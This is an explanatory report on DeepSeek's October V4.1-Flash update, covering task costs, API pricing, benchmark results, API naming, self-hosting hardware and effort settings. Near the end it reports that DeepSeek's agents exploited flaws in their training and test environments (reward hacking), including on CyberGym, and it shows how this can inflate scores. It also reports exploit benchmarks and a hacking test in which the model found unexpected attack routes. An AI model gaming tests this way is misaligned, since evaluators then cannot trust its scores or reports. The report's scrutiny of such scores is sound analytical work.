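However, the October version would still be a Pareto improvement if it solved the same share of tasks for less money. DeepSeek's announcement shows the costs only in an image, so readers have to estimate them.

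In the change log, DeepSeek claims a Pareto optimum "across multiple harnesses", but the chart covers only one. Neither the change log nor the announcement gives costs for any other harness or benchmark. The claim could well be true, since DeepSeek optimized the model for several harnesses, but the published evidence doesn't show that it is.

### How DeepSWE costs compare

Other companies have measured the cost of DeepSWE tasks. The June figures come from a copy of the public leaderboard in theanonymousone (2026), *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. The August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) by Together AI, which hosts open models. Those for GPT-5.6 Luna come from another Together AI test. A forum post, 18924485322 (2026), *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash任务成本远低于GPT-6 Astra，为什么团队收益还要另算？*, gives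 September results from Fireworks, another hosting company.

| Tester | Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacurve (public leaderboard) | Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 70% | $21.63 |
| Datacurve (public leaderboard) | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 67% | $7.23 |
| Together AI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | $8.37 |
| Together AI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.2% | $0.61 |
| Together AI | V4-Pro-0813 | 62.8% | $0.24 |
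| Fireworks | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 74.1% | $6.52 |
| Fireworks | V4.1-Flash, September version, maximum effort | 74.3% | $0.43 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, October version | 77.0% | about $0.19 |

DeepSeek's cost advantage over the most expensive models is too large for differences in testing to explain. Fireworks found that GPT-6 Astra solved the same share of tasks as the September version but cost 15 times as much. The October version would keep most of that advantage even if its true cost were twice the figure in the chart.

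The saving from September to October is much less clear, because Fireworks and DeepSeek may have used different token prices. Fireworks measured $0.43 for the September version, and DeepSeek's chart shows $0.19 for the October version, a drop of more than half. DeepSeek charges half as much off-peak and doesn't say in the caption which rates it used. If it used off-peak rates, the same tasks would cost about $0.37 at peak, only 14% less than the September version.

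An advantage on DeepSWE may also not carry over to other work. In the same Fireworks tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 50.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the September version scored 34.5%. A user with similar expert-level questions would get more correct answers from the more expensive model.

Combining models is sometimes the best option. Together AI calculated that trying V4-Pro first and passing only its failures to GPT-5.6 Sol would solve 83.0% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.35 per task, compared with 72.7% at $8.37 for Sol alone. Every task needs a $0.24 attempt by V4-Pro, and 37.2% need a second attempt by Sol at $8.37, so the average is $0.24 + 0.372 × $8.37 = $3.35. This approach depends on tests that reliably detect failures, which DeepSWE has but many real projects don't.

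### API prices

At peak, DeepSeek charges $0.30 per million fresh input tokens, $0.006 per million cached input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. All three rates are halved off-peak.

The higher rates apply on weekdays from 1 to 4 a.m. and from 6 to 10 a.m. UTC, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and Franzen. Those hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, and evening and night in New York. The higher rates cover 35 of the week's 168 hours, so a job that can wait will rarely have to run at them.

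Suppose an agent's task uses 2 million cached input tokens, 100,000 fresh ones and 40,000 output tokens. At peak prices, it costs:

- cached input: 2 × $0.006 = $0.012
- fresh input: 0.1 × $0.30 = $0.030
- output: 0.04 × $1.20 = $0.048

The total is $0.09. Writing a quarter less output lowers the cost of output to $0.036 and the total to $0.078, a saving of 13%. The bill falls by a smaller percentage than the output because output makes up only 53% of it:

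saving on the bill = output's share of the bill × reduction in output.

The 17% drop in output tokens that Artificial Analysis measured would lower this bill by 9%. The saving would be somewhat larger if the agent also had less cached input to reread. For example, if output and cached input both fell by a quarter, the task would cost $0.075, or 17% less.

Caching affects the cost far more than output length does in this example. If none of the 2.1 million input tokens were cached, the task would cost $0.678, seven and a half times as much. Cutting the output by a quarter would then save less than 2%.

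Output can also be a small part of the bill for expensive models. On the June leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 wrote an average of 119,000 tokens per DeepSWE task. Rai gives its output price in August as $50 per million tokens. At that price, the output cost about $6 per task, little more than a quarter of the $21.63 total.

With the same token counts, the example task would cost $1.50 with Kimi K3, $2.00 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.50 with Claude Opus 5, at the prices Franzen listed in September. That is 17 to 28 times its cost with V4.1-Flash at peak prices. The models would use different numbers of tokens in practice, so these ratios compare prices but not the actual cost of the task. V4.1-Flash wasn't the cheapest model per token. Franzen's table has lower input and output prices for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash and for one version of Meta's Muse Spark.

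The model's position on a cost chart depends on who runs it, because the weights are open and other companies can charge less than DeepSeek. On October 18, a day after the release, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 11 providers. DeepInfra's "flex" option cost $0.078 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.002 for cached input and $0.235 for output. The example task would cost about $0.021 there, less than half of DeepSeek's off-peak price.

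### "Unchanged" since September

DeepSeek's prices for 1017 are the same as for the September version, but much higher than in July. V4-Flash-0731 started at $0.14 for fresh input and $0.28 for output. DeepSeek raised those prices on August 16 and introduced peak rates "to allocate resources more reasonably". It lowered them in September when it released V4.1-Flash.

The table gives prices per million tokens, at peak from August on. The last column is the cost of the example task.

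| In effect from (2026) | Model | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | V4-Flash-0731 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.031 |
| August 16 | V4-Flash-0731 | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.125 |
| September 10 | V4.1-Flash | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.090 |

The same tokens now cost almost three times as much at peak as they did in July. Even off-peak, the example task costs $0.045, or 46% more.

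In September, DeepSeek cut the price of cached input by 57% but the price of output by only 9%. Its announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, attributed the lower prices to the more efficient architecture. The smaller KV cache in particular makes cached input cheaper to provide. Output is now a larger part of the bill than it was in July, so customers save a larger percentage when the model writes less. On the example task, a quarter less output would have saved 9% in July and saves 13% now.

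The August price increase also took V4-Flash off the Pareto frontier, though its weights hadn't changed. At launch it was on the frontier of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, meaning that no model the company tracked was both smarter and cheaper per task (*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*). It scored 50 at about $0.028 per task, according to a chart Willison describes in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. Its token prices then rose to between 3.1 and 5 times their earlier levels, which implies a cost of $0.09 to $0.14 per task at peak. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52 and cost less, at $0.05 per task.

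### Artificial Analysis' cost per task

Artificial Analysis puts the October version's average cost at $0.26 per task on its Intelligence Index, at maximum effort. To get this figure, it multiplies the tokens used in each test by their prices, divides by the number of tasks, and weights the ten results as the index does. The calculation uses DeepSeek's peak rates, and the same work would cost $0.13 off-peak.

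That is nearly three times the cost of the example task, mainly because the model used more tokens. If the 17% drop in output applies to the average task, the October version wrote about 74,000 output tokens per task, which would cost $0.09. Input would then make up the other $0.17, or about two-thirds of the total.

The update saved roughly 15,000 output tokens per task, which would have cost just under $0.02. If input stayed the same, the cost per task fell from about $0.28 to $0.26, or by 6 to 7%. The saving would be larger if the October version also takes fewer steps, because it would then process less input.

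The October version's input and output prices per token are both about 30% below the median for large open-weights models, but it ranks only 21st of 43 for cost per task. Its long outputs probably offset much of the price advantage.

The $0.26 isn't directly comparable with the $0.028 for V4-Flash-0731, because Artificial Analysis's July figure is based on the old prices and on version 4.1 of the index, which has different and partly easier tests. DeepSeek's peak prices for V4.1-Flash are 2.1 to 4.3 times the July prices, depending on the type of token. At July's prices, the October version's tasks would have cost 6 to 12 cents. The rest of the difference comes from using more tokens, or more of the expensive kinds, which may be due to harder tests as much as to a less economical model. The scores of 50 in July and 45 in October aren't comparable either, so they don't show that the model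 got worse.

For the same reason, the $0.26 shouldn't be compared with rivals' costs on the older index. 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* gives those costs as $0.86 per task for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 might also cost more on the newer tests, so dividing $3.15 by $0.26 doesn't show that DeepSeek's cost advantage over it has shrunk from 105-fold to 12-fold.

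## Do tests by others agree?

The best outside evidence on the model's abilities is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests that DeepSeek didn't choose. It shows a clear improvement from September to October. Outsiders who tested the September version mostly got results close to DeepSeek's own.

### From 39 to 45 on the Intelligence Index

At maximum effort, the October version scores 45 on version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis ranks it second among 121 open-weights models with more than 150 billion parameters, a group with a median score of 19.

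The September model scored 40 at launch, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), but that was on version 4.3 of the test. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* gives it 39 on version 4.3.2, so the like-for-like gain is six points, or slightly less before rounding.

The drop from 40 to 39 came from a change of scale. In two of the ten tests, AI judges compare pairs of models' work, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into ratings like those used in chess. For version 4.3.2, it recalculated these ratings and set the September version's rating on one test, GDPval-AA, to 1600 as a reference point, down from 1632. The index counts a rating as (rating − 500) ÷ 2000, so the new ratings lowered the total by only about 0.2 points. If nothing else changed, the score fell from just above 39.5 to just below it, and the true gain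 in October was between 5.0 and 6.2 points.

The table gives the weights from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and the scores of the September version and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on version 4.3.2.

| Test | What it measures | Weight | September version | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with many files | 15% | 1421 | 1501 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | 15% | −5 | 20 |
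| GDPval-AA | Work tasks from 44 occupations | 10% | 1600 | 1540 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | 27% | 13% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | 52% | 59% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 10% | 39% | 47% |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work in business software | 5% | 69% | 58% |
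| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | 84% | 89% |

DeepSeek published October scores for ten benchmarks, which include three of these tests in some form: Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench. If the model improved as much on Artificial Analysis' editions as on DeepSeek's, those three tests raised the index by about 1.9 points. The other three or four points must then have come from the remaining seven tests, an average gain of four to six points on each. If the three shared tests had produced the whole increase, their scores would have had to rise by an average of at least 20 points.

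This eases the worry that DeepSeek published October scores only for benchmarks that had improved. The October version probably got better at several kinds of work that DeepSeek's list leaves out. The index doesn't include DeepSWE, ProgramBench, NL2Repo-Bench or the three visual tests, so it can't confirm the gains on them.

The choice of tests also affects how the model compares with its rivals. In DeepSeek's comparison, the September version beat Kimi K3 on nine of ten benchmarks, most of them agent or visual tests. On the index, Kimi K3 leads on seven of ten tests and by five points overall. More than half of the five-point lead comes from AA-Omniscience, which adds points for correct answers, deducts points for made-up ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. The September version scored −5, so it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Its base model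 was also weaker than V4-Pro on factual recall.

The October version scored one point higher than Kimi K3's 44, which is too small a gap to rank the two. That is a good result for its size, since Kimi K3 has five times as many total parameters and more than six times as many active ones.

### Checking DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis got nearly the same score for the September version on the 2,158 text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek reported 39.1, and Artificial Analysis measured 39%. Fireworks got only 34.5% on the exam, so the two outside testers differed more from each other than Artificial Analysis did from DeepSeek. On DeepSWE, Fireworks' result was within 0.1 points of DeepSeek's.

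The results for Terminal-Bench 4.0 are further apart. DeepSeek reported 31.2% for the September version, and Artificial Analysis measured 27%. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, for 198 attempts in total, using a harness called mini-swe-agent with a limit of 500 steps per attempt. The four-point difference is about eight attempts. The standard error of the 27% is about three points, so chance alone could explain the difference. DeepSeek also used a different harness.

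DeepSeek's October score on this benchmark is 42.3%, a gain of 11.1 points. With 198 attempts per version, Artificial Analysis can detect a gain of that size but can't measure it precisely, since the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2 to 20 points. The total of 45 doesn't show how much the Terminal-Bench score rose, so it can't be used to check the 42.3%.

AutomationBench offers some evidence against test leakage, where a model has seen a test's tasks or answers during training. DeepSeek uses the public tasks, while Artificial Analysis uses 657 private ones. The September version's scores, 54.8 and 69, aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for incomplete tasks and no credit if the agent does something forbidden. Its leads over Kimi K3 are more comparable, at 8 points on the public tasks and 11 on the private ones. If V4.1-Flash had done well mainly by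 memorizing the public tasks, its lead should have shrunk on the private ones.

### Results from users and researchers

Three days after its release, the October version ranked first among open models on the company Arena's leaderboards for agents and for web development. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a news brief that the site labels as AI-generated, puts the model 11th overall, so the ten entries above it must be closed models.

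The agent ranking draws on 7,498 sessions with real users. According to the brief, the model came first among open models on four measures: how often users confirmed a task had succeeded, the balance of their praise and complaints, how reliably its shell commands ran, and how well it followed corrections. It ranked seventh among all models on "tool hallucination", with a rate of 0.48%. The term probably means calling tools that don't exist or inventing their results.

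Users bring their own tasks to such a test, so a model can't have memorized the answers, and the tasks are closer to ordinary use than those in a benchmark. But some models may get easier tasks or more forgiving users than others. The brief also gives no result for the September version, so the ranking is little help in judging how much the update improved the model.

The research paper *SLIC* (2026) may have measured the update's effect by accident. It tested V4.1-Flash on 840 tasks in which a model adjusts an analog circuit design over several rounds. The researchers ran the tasks in two batches of 420 at different times, with the same prompts and API model name. V4.1-Flash solved 35.3% of one batch and 41.9% of the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 91.0% and 90.2%, so the batches were probably about equally hard. *SLIC* suggests that DeepSeek may have changed the model or the software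 that runs it.

The switch to 1017 could explain the 6.6-point difference if the two batches fell on either side of October 17. The difference is between 2.0 and 3.4 standard errors, depending on how similar the three attempts at each task were, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because DeepSeek replaced the September version under the same API name, a paper that reports only that name doesn't identify which version it tested.

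*LiveSearch* (2026) tests how well agents find financial data on the open web. V4.1-Flash came first of six models with 76.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 74.5%. The half-point lead over Opus 5 is too small to establish which of the two is better. The leaderboard lists the model only as "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash", so it is unclear whether the September or October version was tested. An example in the paper uses correct answers from September 14, when the September version was current, but the paper appeared in October.

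### Why scores for the same model differ

Testers who use the same tasks and weights still have to choose how to run and grade the test, and reasoning effort is one of the choices that affect scores most. On the newer version 5.0.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis gives the October version a score of 33 at maximum effort, 29 at high effort and 19 with reasoning turned off. DeepSeek also measures at maximum effort, so someone who uses the model's default effort of 50 should expect lower scores than either tester reports at maximum.

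Results also depend on how much text an agent can see. In Artificial Analysis' Terminal-Bench runs, the model always receives the full record of its work. Some other harnesses summarize older parts to save space, and the model may then lose a detail it needs. A model that can read a million tokens needs such summaries less, so it may do relatively better in a harness without them.

The document test GDP.pdf has a similar problem. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those from Surge AI, which created the test, although the tasks are identical. Artificial Analysis extracts the text of every page and sends it with page images, while Surge AI sends the original PDF file and uses a different AI model as the grader.

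Testers also count repeated attempts in different ways. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task. A test that averages the attempts gives it 80%. A test that counts the task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, as DeepSeek does for ZeroBench, gives it almost 100%. A test that requires all five to succeed gives it 33%. Only the last figure measures how often the model would complete five such tasks in a row without a mistake.

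Some testers also check whether an agent looked up the solution to a coding task. In FrontierCode, a test of changes to open-source software, Artificial Analysis scores such attempts as zero. A tester who doesn't check for this would report a higher score for the same behavior.

### Standing in December 2026

The October version scored 33 on the current index, which is harder than the one on which the model scored 45, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model got worse. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 of the index in October and 5.0.1 in November. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions, added FrontierCode and a set of scientific research tasks, and kept only the 40 hardest of CritPt's 70 problems. It also dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. The September version scored well above 50% on AA-LCR and slightly above 50% on the other two, so removing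 them would lower its total even without harder replacements.

The October version is DeepSeek's strongest model on the current index. V4-Pro-0813 scores ten points lower, with 23 at maximum effort. The October version scores 29 at high effort, and without reasoning it comes within four points of V4-Pro-0813's maximum-effort score.

The model's place among other companies' open models is less certain. It ranked second on version 4.3.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis stopped using in October, so that result dates from October at the latest. Its first place on Arena dates from October 20. These results make it one of the best open models of October, but not necessarily of December. The score of 33 can't be compared with Kimi K3's 44, which comes from the older index.

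The best closed models are still ahead overall. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* describes the October version as closer to frontier models than its predecessor, which fits both the index and Arena's ranking. But the gap depends heavily on the task. Fireworks found the September version level with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, while Astra succeeded more than twice as often on the circuit tasks in *SLIC*. One attempt at every task in that study cost about $76 with V4.1-Flash and $276 with Astra, but a buyer who needs reliable results might well prefer Astra.

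CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the earlier DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It based the estimate on nine benchmarks in five areas, including software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. Two were held-out tests, which makes memorized answers less likely to distort the result. The estimate predates V4.1-Flash, and both DeepSeek and its American rivals have released stronger models since, so the gap for the October version could be smaller or larger.

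## What changes for people who use or run the model?

In DeepSeek's API, the model name deepseek-flash referred to the September version until October 17 and has referred to the October version since, so customers got the new model without changing their code. They apparently couldn't keep the old one, because DeepSeek lists no separate API name for it. Anyone who still needs the September version has to run the published weights or find a hosting company that does.

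### One name, several models

The API names of the retired V4-Flash models also now route to V4.1-Flash. A program written in April to call deepseek-v4-flash has therefore used four models: the preview, the July version, the September version of V4.1-Flash and, presumably, the October one. DeepSeek calls this routing temporary, so owners of such programs will need to switch to deepseek-flash before the old name stops working.

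DeepSeek sometimes gives a single version its own name. TechNode (2026) reported that developers could try V4.1-Flash in early September under the name deepseek-v4.1-flash-expires-on-0910. If DeepSeek had given the September version a similar name, customers would have had a few weeks to compare it with its successor.

The switch matters most to people who tuned prompts or programs to the September version. A prompt that tells the model to check its work three times may have helped in September but only waste tokens now. A program that relies on a certain answer layout may fail if the new weights format answers differently. Researchers who tested deepseek-flash both before and after October 17 have combined results from two models, as may have happened in the *SLIC* study of circuit design. Readers can interpret such results only if the researchers report the test dates and effort setting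 as well as the API name.

Not every changed answer is due to the update, because the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt. Developers often reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. DeepSeek's *思考模式*, a guide to the reasoning mode, explains that the API accepts this setting but ignores it while reasoning is on. Suppose the model passed 90 of a company's 100 tests in September and 86 in October. The drop of four could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points if the attempts are independent. To tell, the company would need to run each test several times on both versions. If it didn't do this with the September version before October 17, it can no longer do so through DeepSeek's API.

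### The plan to replace V4-Pro

In September, DeepSeek planned a more drastic replacement. It gave customers four days' notice in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that from September 14, V4.1-Flash would answer all requests for deepseek-v4-pro, at V4.1-Flash prices, until a V4.1-Pro came out. DeepSeek justified the plan in an email to customers, which forum user lionkor (2026) posted in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, by saying that V4.1-Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics".

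DeepSeek's own scores contradict that. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists 42.7 for V4-Pro and 36.8 for the September version on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and 92.4 and 90.9 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A customer who moved from V4-Pro to the September version for expert questions would have paid less than a third as much per token but probably received more wrong answers.

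Before the deadline, DeepSeek dropped its plan to retire V4-Pro, citing user demand, and kept the model available at its old prices. Articles from launch week, such as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, describe the original plan.

The October switch was milder than the deepseek-v4-pro switch would have been, since the new model has the same size and design as the old one and the name deepseek-flash doesn't specify a version. The deepseek-v4-pro switch would have put a model with about a third as many parameters behind a name that suggests a particular model. But DeepSeek did give V4-Flash customers a model with a different architecture under their old name on September 10, and it didn't reverse that change.

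The October version scored 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, almost the same as V4-Pro, so customers who stayed with V4-Pro for such questions have a reason to compare the two again. Yotta Labs recommends keeping the model name in a configuration file, where it is easy to change. That helps when a provider retires a name, but not when it changes the weights behind the name. Customers can detect such a change only by repeating tests and keeping the results.

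### Running the weights

People who run the model themselves can choose either version, since both are on Hugging Face. The vLLM command is the same for both except for the name of the download. vLLM uses the October version by default and recommends the September one for reproducing earlier results.

The download named DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still contains the September weights. The October weights are only in the download named DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. Someone who runs V4.1-Flash on a private server may have a different model from someone who uses V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's API.

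Each version takes up about 511 GB on disk, so keeping both requires just over a terabyte. vLLM's recommended minimum for running one is 614 GB of GPU memory, which is the size of the files plus 20% for working space. A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB and is the simplest realistic choice. Servers with less GPU memory can work if the Engram lookup tables stay in the server's ordinary memory.

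| Hardware | GPU memory | Engram tables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | On the GPUs | Fits, with ample room for the KV cache |
| 4 Nvidia GB200 | 768 GB | On the GPUs | Fits |
| 4 Nvidia H200 | 564 GB | In ordinary memory | Fits, with room for a KV cache of about 20 million tokens |
| 2 AMD MI355X | 576 GB | In ordinary memory | Fits |
| 2 AMD MI300X | 384 GB | In ordinary memory | Doesn't start, because no room is left for the KV cache |
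| 1 Nvidia GB300 (DGX Station) | 252 GB | In ordinary memory, with some of the experts | Fits, at about 90 tokens per second for one user |

Yotta Labs had advised against planning for four H200s until someone published a working setup. vLLM has since made four its default number of H200s. It took its measurements with the September version. The October version needs the same amount of memory but may run at a slightly different speed.

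An ordinary desktop computer has far too little memory to run V4.1-Flash. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* offers a compressed model for "your own high-end computer", but that is a version of the older V4-Flash, whose original files take up 167 GB. The files of V4.1-Flash are three times as large, and a computer with 128 GB of memory could hold only a quarter of them. Further compression wouldn't easily solve this, because the experts already use 4-bit numbers and would need about 140 GB even at 2 bits.

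A desktop could leave the experts on its solid-state drive and read them when needed, but the model would be too slow for most agent work, even if frequently used experts stayed in memory to reduce reading. Each output token uses about 10 billion expert parameters, or 5 GB. A drive that reads 7 GB per second would take 0.7 seconds to load all of them, so a task with 40,000 output tokens would take about eight hours.

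The DGX Station in the table fits beside a desk, but it has much more memory than a typical desktop, with 252 GB on its GPU and another 496 GB of ordinary memory. The model occupies most of both. With 16 users at once, it generates about 420 tokens per second in total, or about 26 for each user. The first start takes more than an hour because the software tests different ways of running the calculations. Later starts take about seven minutes.

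The download also lacks some services that DeepSeek added to its API in November, such as web search and reading uploaded office files. These services aren't part of the model's weights, so people who run their own copy have to provide replacements.

### "High" effort means two different things

Most programs set the reasoning effort with a word instead of a number, and the same word can stand for different numbers. According to vLLM, DeepSeek's API translates low, high and max into 50, 75 and 100. The open release translates low, high, xhigh and max into 25, 50, 75 and 100. DeepSeek's guide doesn't give the numbers but explains how the API treats other words.

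| Setting in the request | Effort on DeepSeek's API | Effort in the open release |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 75 | 50 |
| minimal | 50 | Rejected |
| low | 50 | 25 |
| medium | 75 | Rejected |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | 75 | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |

Users who never change the setting get more reasoning from the API than from the open release. A company that moves from the API to its own server without adjusting the setting may see shorter outputs and somewhat lower accuracy, and wrongly blame the server software or a difference in the weights.

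This mismatch can easily spoil a comparison between September and October, because DeepSeek's API now offers only one of the two versions. In the earlier made-up problem, where every 25 points of effort add 8,000 reasoning tokens, the September version uses 20,900 tokens at effort 50 and 28,900 at effort 75. If the October version uses 17% fewer at every setting, it uses about 17,300 and 24,000.

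At "high", the October version's outputs are 17% shorter than September's, both on a private server and through the API, but comparing one setup with the other gives a misleading figure. A tester who runs the September weights privately and the October version through the API would see outputs grow from 20,900 tokens to 24,000, an apparent increase of 15%. A tester who compares saved API results from September with the October weights run privately would see a drop from 28,900 tokens to 17,300, an apparent cut of 40%.

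To avoid this, testers can use "max", which means 100 in both places, or send a number to the open release, which accepts any whole number from 1 to 100. The API's "high" corresponds to 75. Another option may be deepseek-recipe, a component DeepSeek published on October 20. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026) reports that deepseek-recipe processes requests exactly as the official API does, so it should treat the effort words the same way.

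The meaning of these words has also changed. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, an English version of the guide from the summer, xhigh meant max for V4-Pro but high for V4-Flash. It now means high for both, so a program that has been sending xhigh to V4-Pro since then now gets less reasoning, even though its request hasn't changed.

### Harness versions and search fees

DeepSeek recommends using the October model with DeepSeek Harness 0.2.1-rc.1 or later. Version 0.2.1-rc.1 is a release candidate ("rc"), a nearly finished version that still needs testing, so a cautious company may prefer to wait for a later, finished one. The new model also works with older versions of Harness, because the way to call it hasn't changed.

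When a request gives the model tools, people who write their own harness have to send all the reasoning from earlier steps back to DeepSeek's API, which returns an error if any is missing. Shorter reasoning therefore also reduces the input in agent work. It doesn't do so in conversations without tools, because the API ignores old reasoning there.

A new fee for web searches could offset some of the savings. According to DeepSeek, searches through its server were free in DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code and Codex until October 31, and have cost $0.75 per 1,000 calls since then. At that price, 20 searches add 1.5 cents to a task. If the task's tokens cost 9 cents at peak prices, that is a 17% increase, which is more than the shorter outputs are likely to save.

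### Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek has also made it easier to run the model without Nvidia hardware. On October 20 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own large-scale services, which supports both Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). On December 1 it added the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend for its customers. The code has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use.

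TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial customer traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half of them got their first output token within 277 milliseconds, and each output stream ran at about 138 tokens per second. The reports don't name the October version, but DeepSeek's API had used it for six weeks by then.

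The 277 milliseconds are less impressive than they look because most of the input was cached. 凤凰网's December report gives a cache hit rate of 97.2%, which left about 2,800 uncached tokens to process in the average request. One Ascend card at full load processes about 26,000 uncached tokens per second, so without caching the average request would need nearly four seconds of one card's full capacity, though several cards can share the work. A company whose users mostly send new documents should expect much longer waits than DeepSeek's customers had.

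The same report's headline gives 138 tokens per second as the output of one card, but its text gives that figure as the speed of one stream. The difference matters to anyone deciding how many cards to buy, because a card can serve many streams at once.

DeepSeek's 138 tokens per second on Ascend is 40% below the 230 that Artificial Analysis lists for the October version. DeepSeek measured live traffic with very long inputs, while Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so the gap doesn't show that Ascend is 40% slower than Nvidia's chips. But if DeepSeek sends some requests to Ascend and others to Nvidia hardware, customers could see different speeds from the same weights at the same price.

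## What is known about the model's safety and misuse?

DeepSeek's announcement of the October version presents benchmark results, demonstrations and a search service, but no safety evaluation, such as tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests or accepts human control. Most of what is known comes from the September technical report and from outsiders, some of whom tested other DeepSeek models.

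### Cybersecurity scores

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, gives scores for the September version on three cybersecurity benchmarks. In CyberGym, an agent receives a program's source code and a description of a known vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers it. SEC-Bench Pro consists of long software security tasks. ExploitGym tests the harder step of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, or exploit.

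| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash, September version | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 80.0 | – | 84.5 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9 | 56.4 | 62.8 | – | – | – | 74.3 |
| ExploitGym | 1.8 | 5.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 | – | 22.1 | 33.7 |

DeepSeek calls the September version's results a new state of the art among open-source models, but the evidence comes mainly from CyberGym. The model leads GLM-5.3 by only 0.3 points on ExploitGym, and the table lists no SEC-Bench Pro score for another company's open model. On ExploitGym, the September version succeeded more than eight times as often as V4-Flash, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high as the September version. The September version was therefore much further behind GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits than at triggering known flaws.

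DeepSeek's change log lists no October scores for any of the three. The October version is better at related work, such as command-line tasks, so its cybersecurity scores may well be higher. DeepSeek encourages people to use the model's cybersecurity abilities for defense, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

### Agents that exploit the test

DeepSeek reports that its agents exploited flaws in their environments during training and looked for flaws to exploit during testing, including on CyberGym, despite the company's precautions. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns credit without doing the task as intended.

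It can make a benchmark score too high. If an agent solves a share s of the tasks as intended, and gets credit for a share h of the rest by exploiting a flaw, then

score = s + (1 − s) × h.

Suppose the September version could properly solve 84.5% of CyberGym's tasks, which would match GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If it also got credit for 23% of the remaining tasks by exploiting flaws, it would score 88.1%, and its whole lead would come from reward hacking. DeepSeek doesn't report that percentage, and rival models may also exploit flaws, so this doesn't show that the lead is false. But a lead of a few points is weak evidence of greater ability unless someone has checked how the model earned its score.

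The security company Enclave tested the September version on its own hacking benchmark. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) reports that the model ran its own code on all 11 vulnerable targets, and that the accepted runs cost $4.65 in total. Enclave then reviewed every command and found that six of the attacks followed the route the benchmark's designers had planned, while five used routes they hadn't expected.

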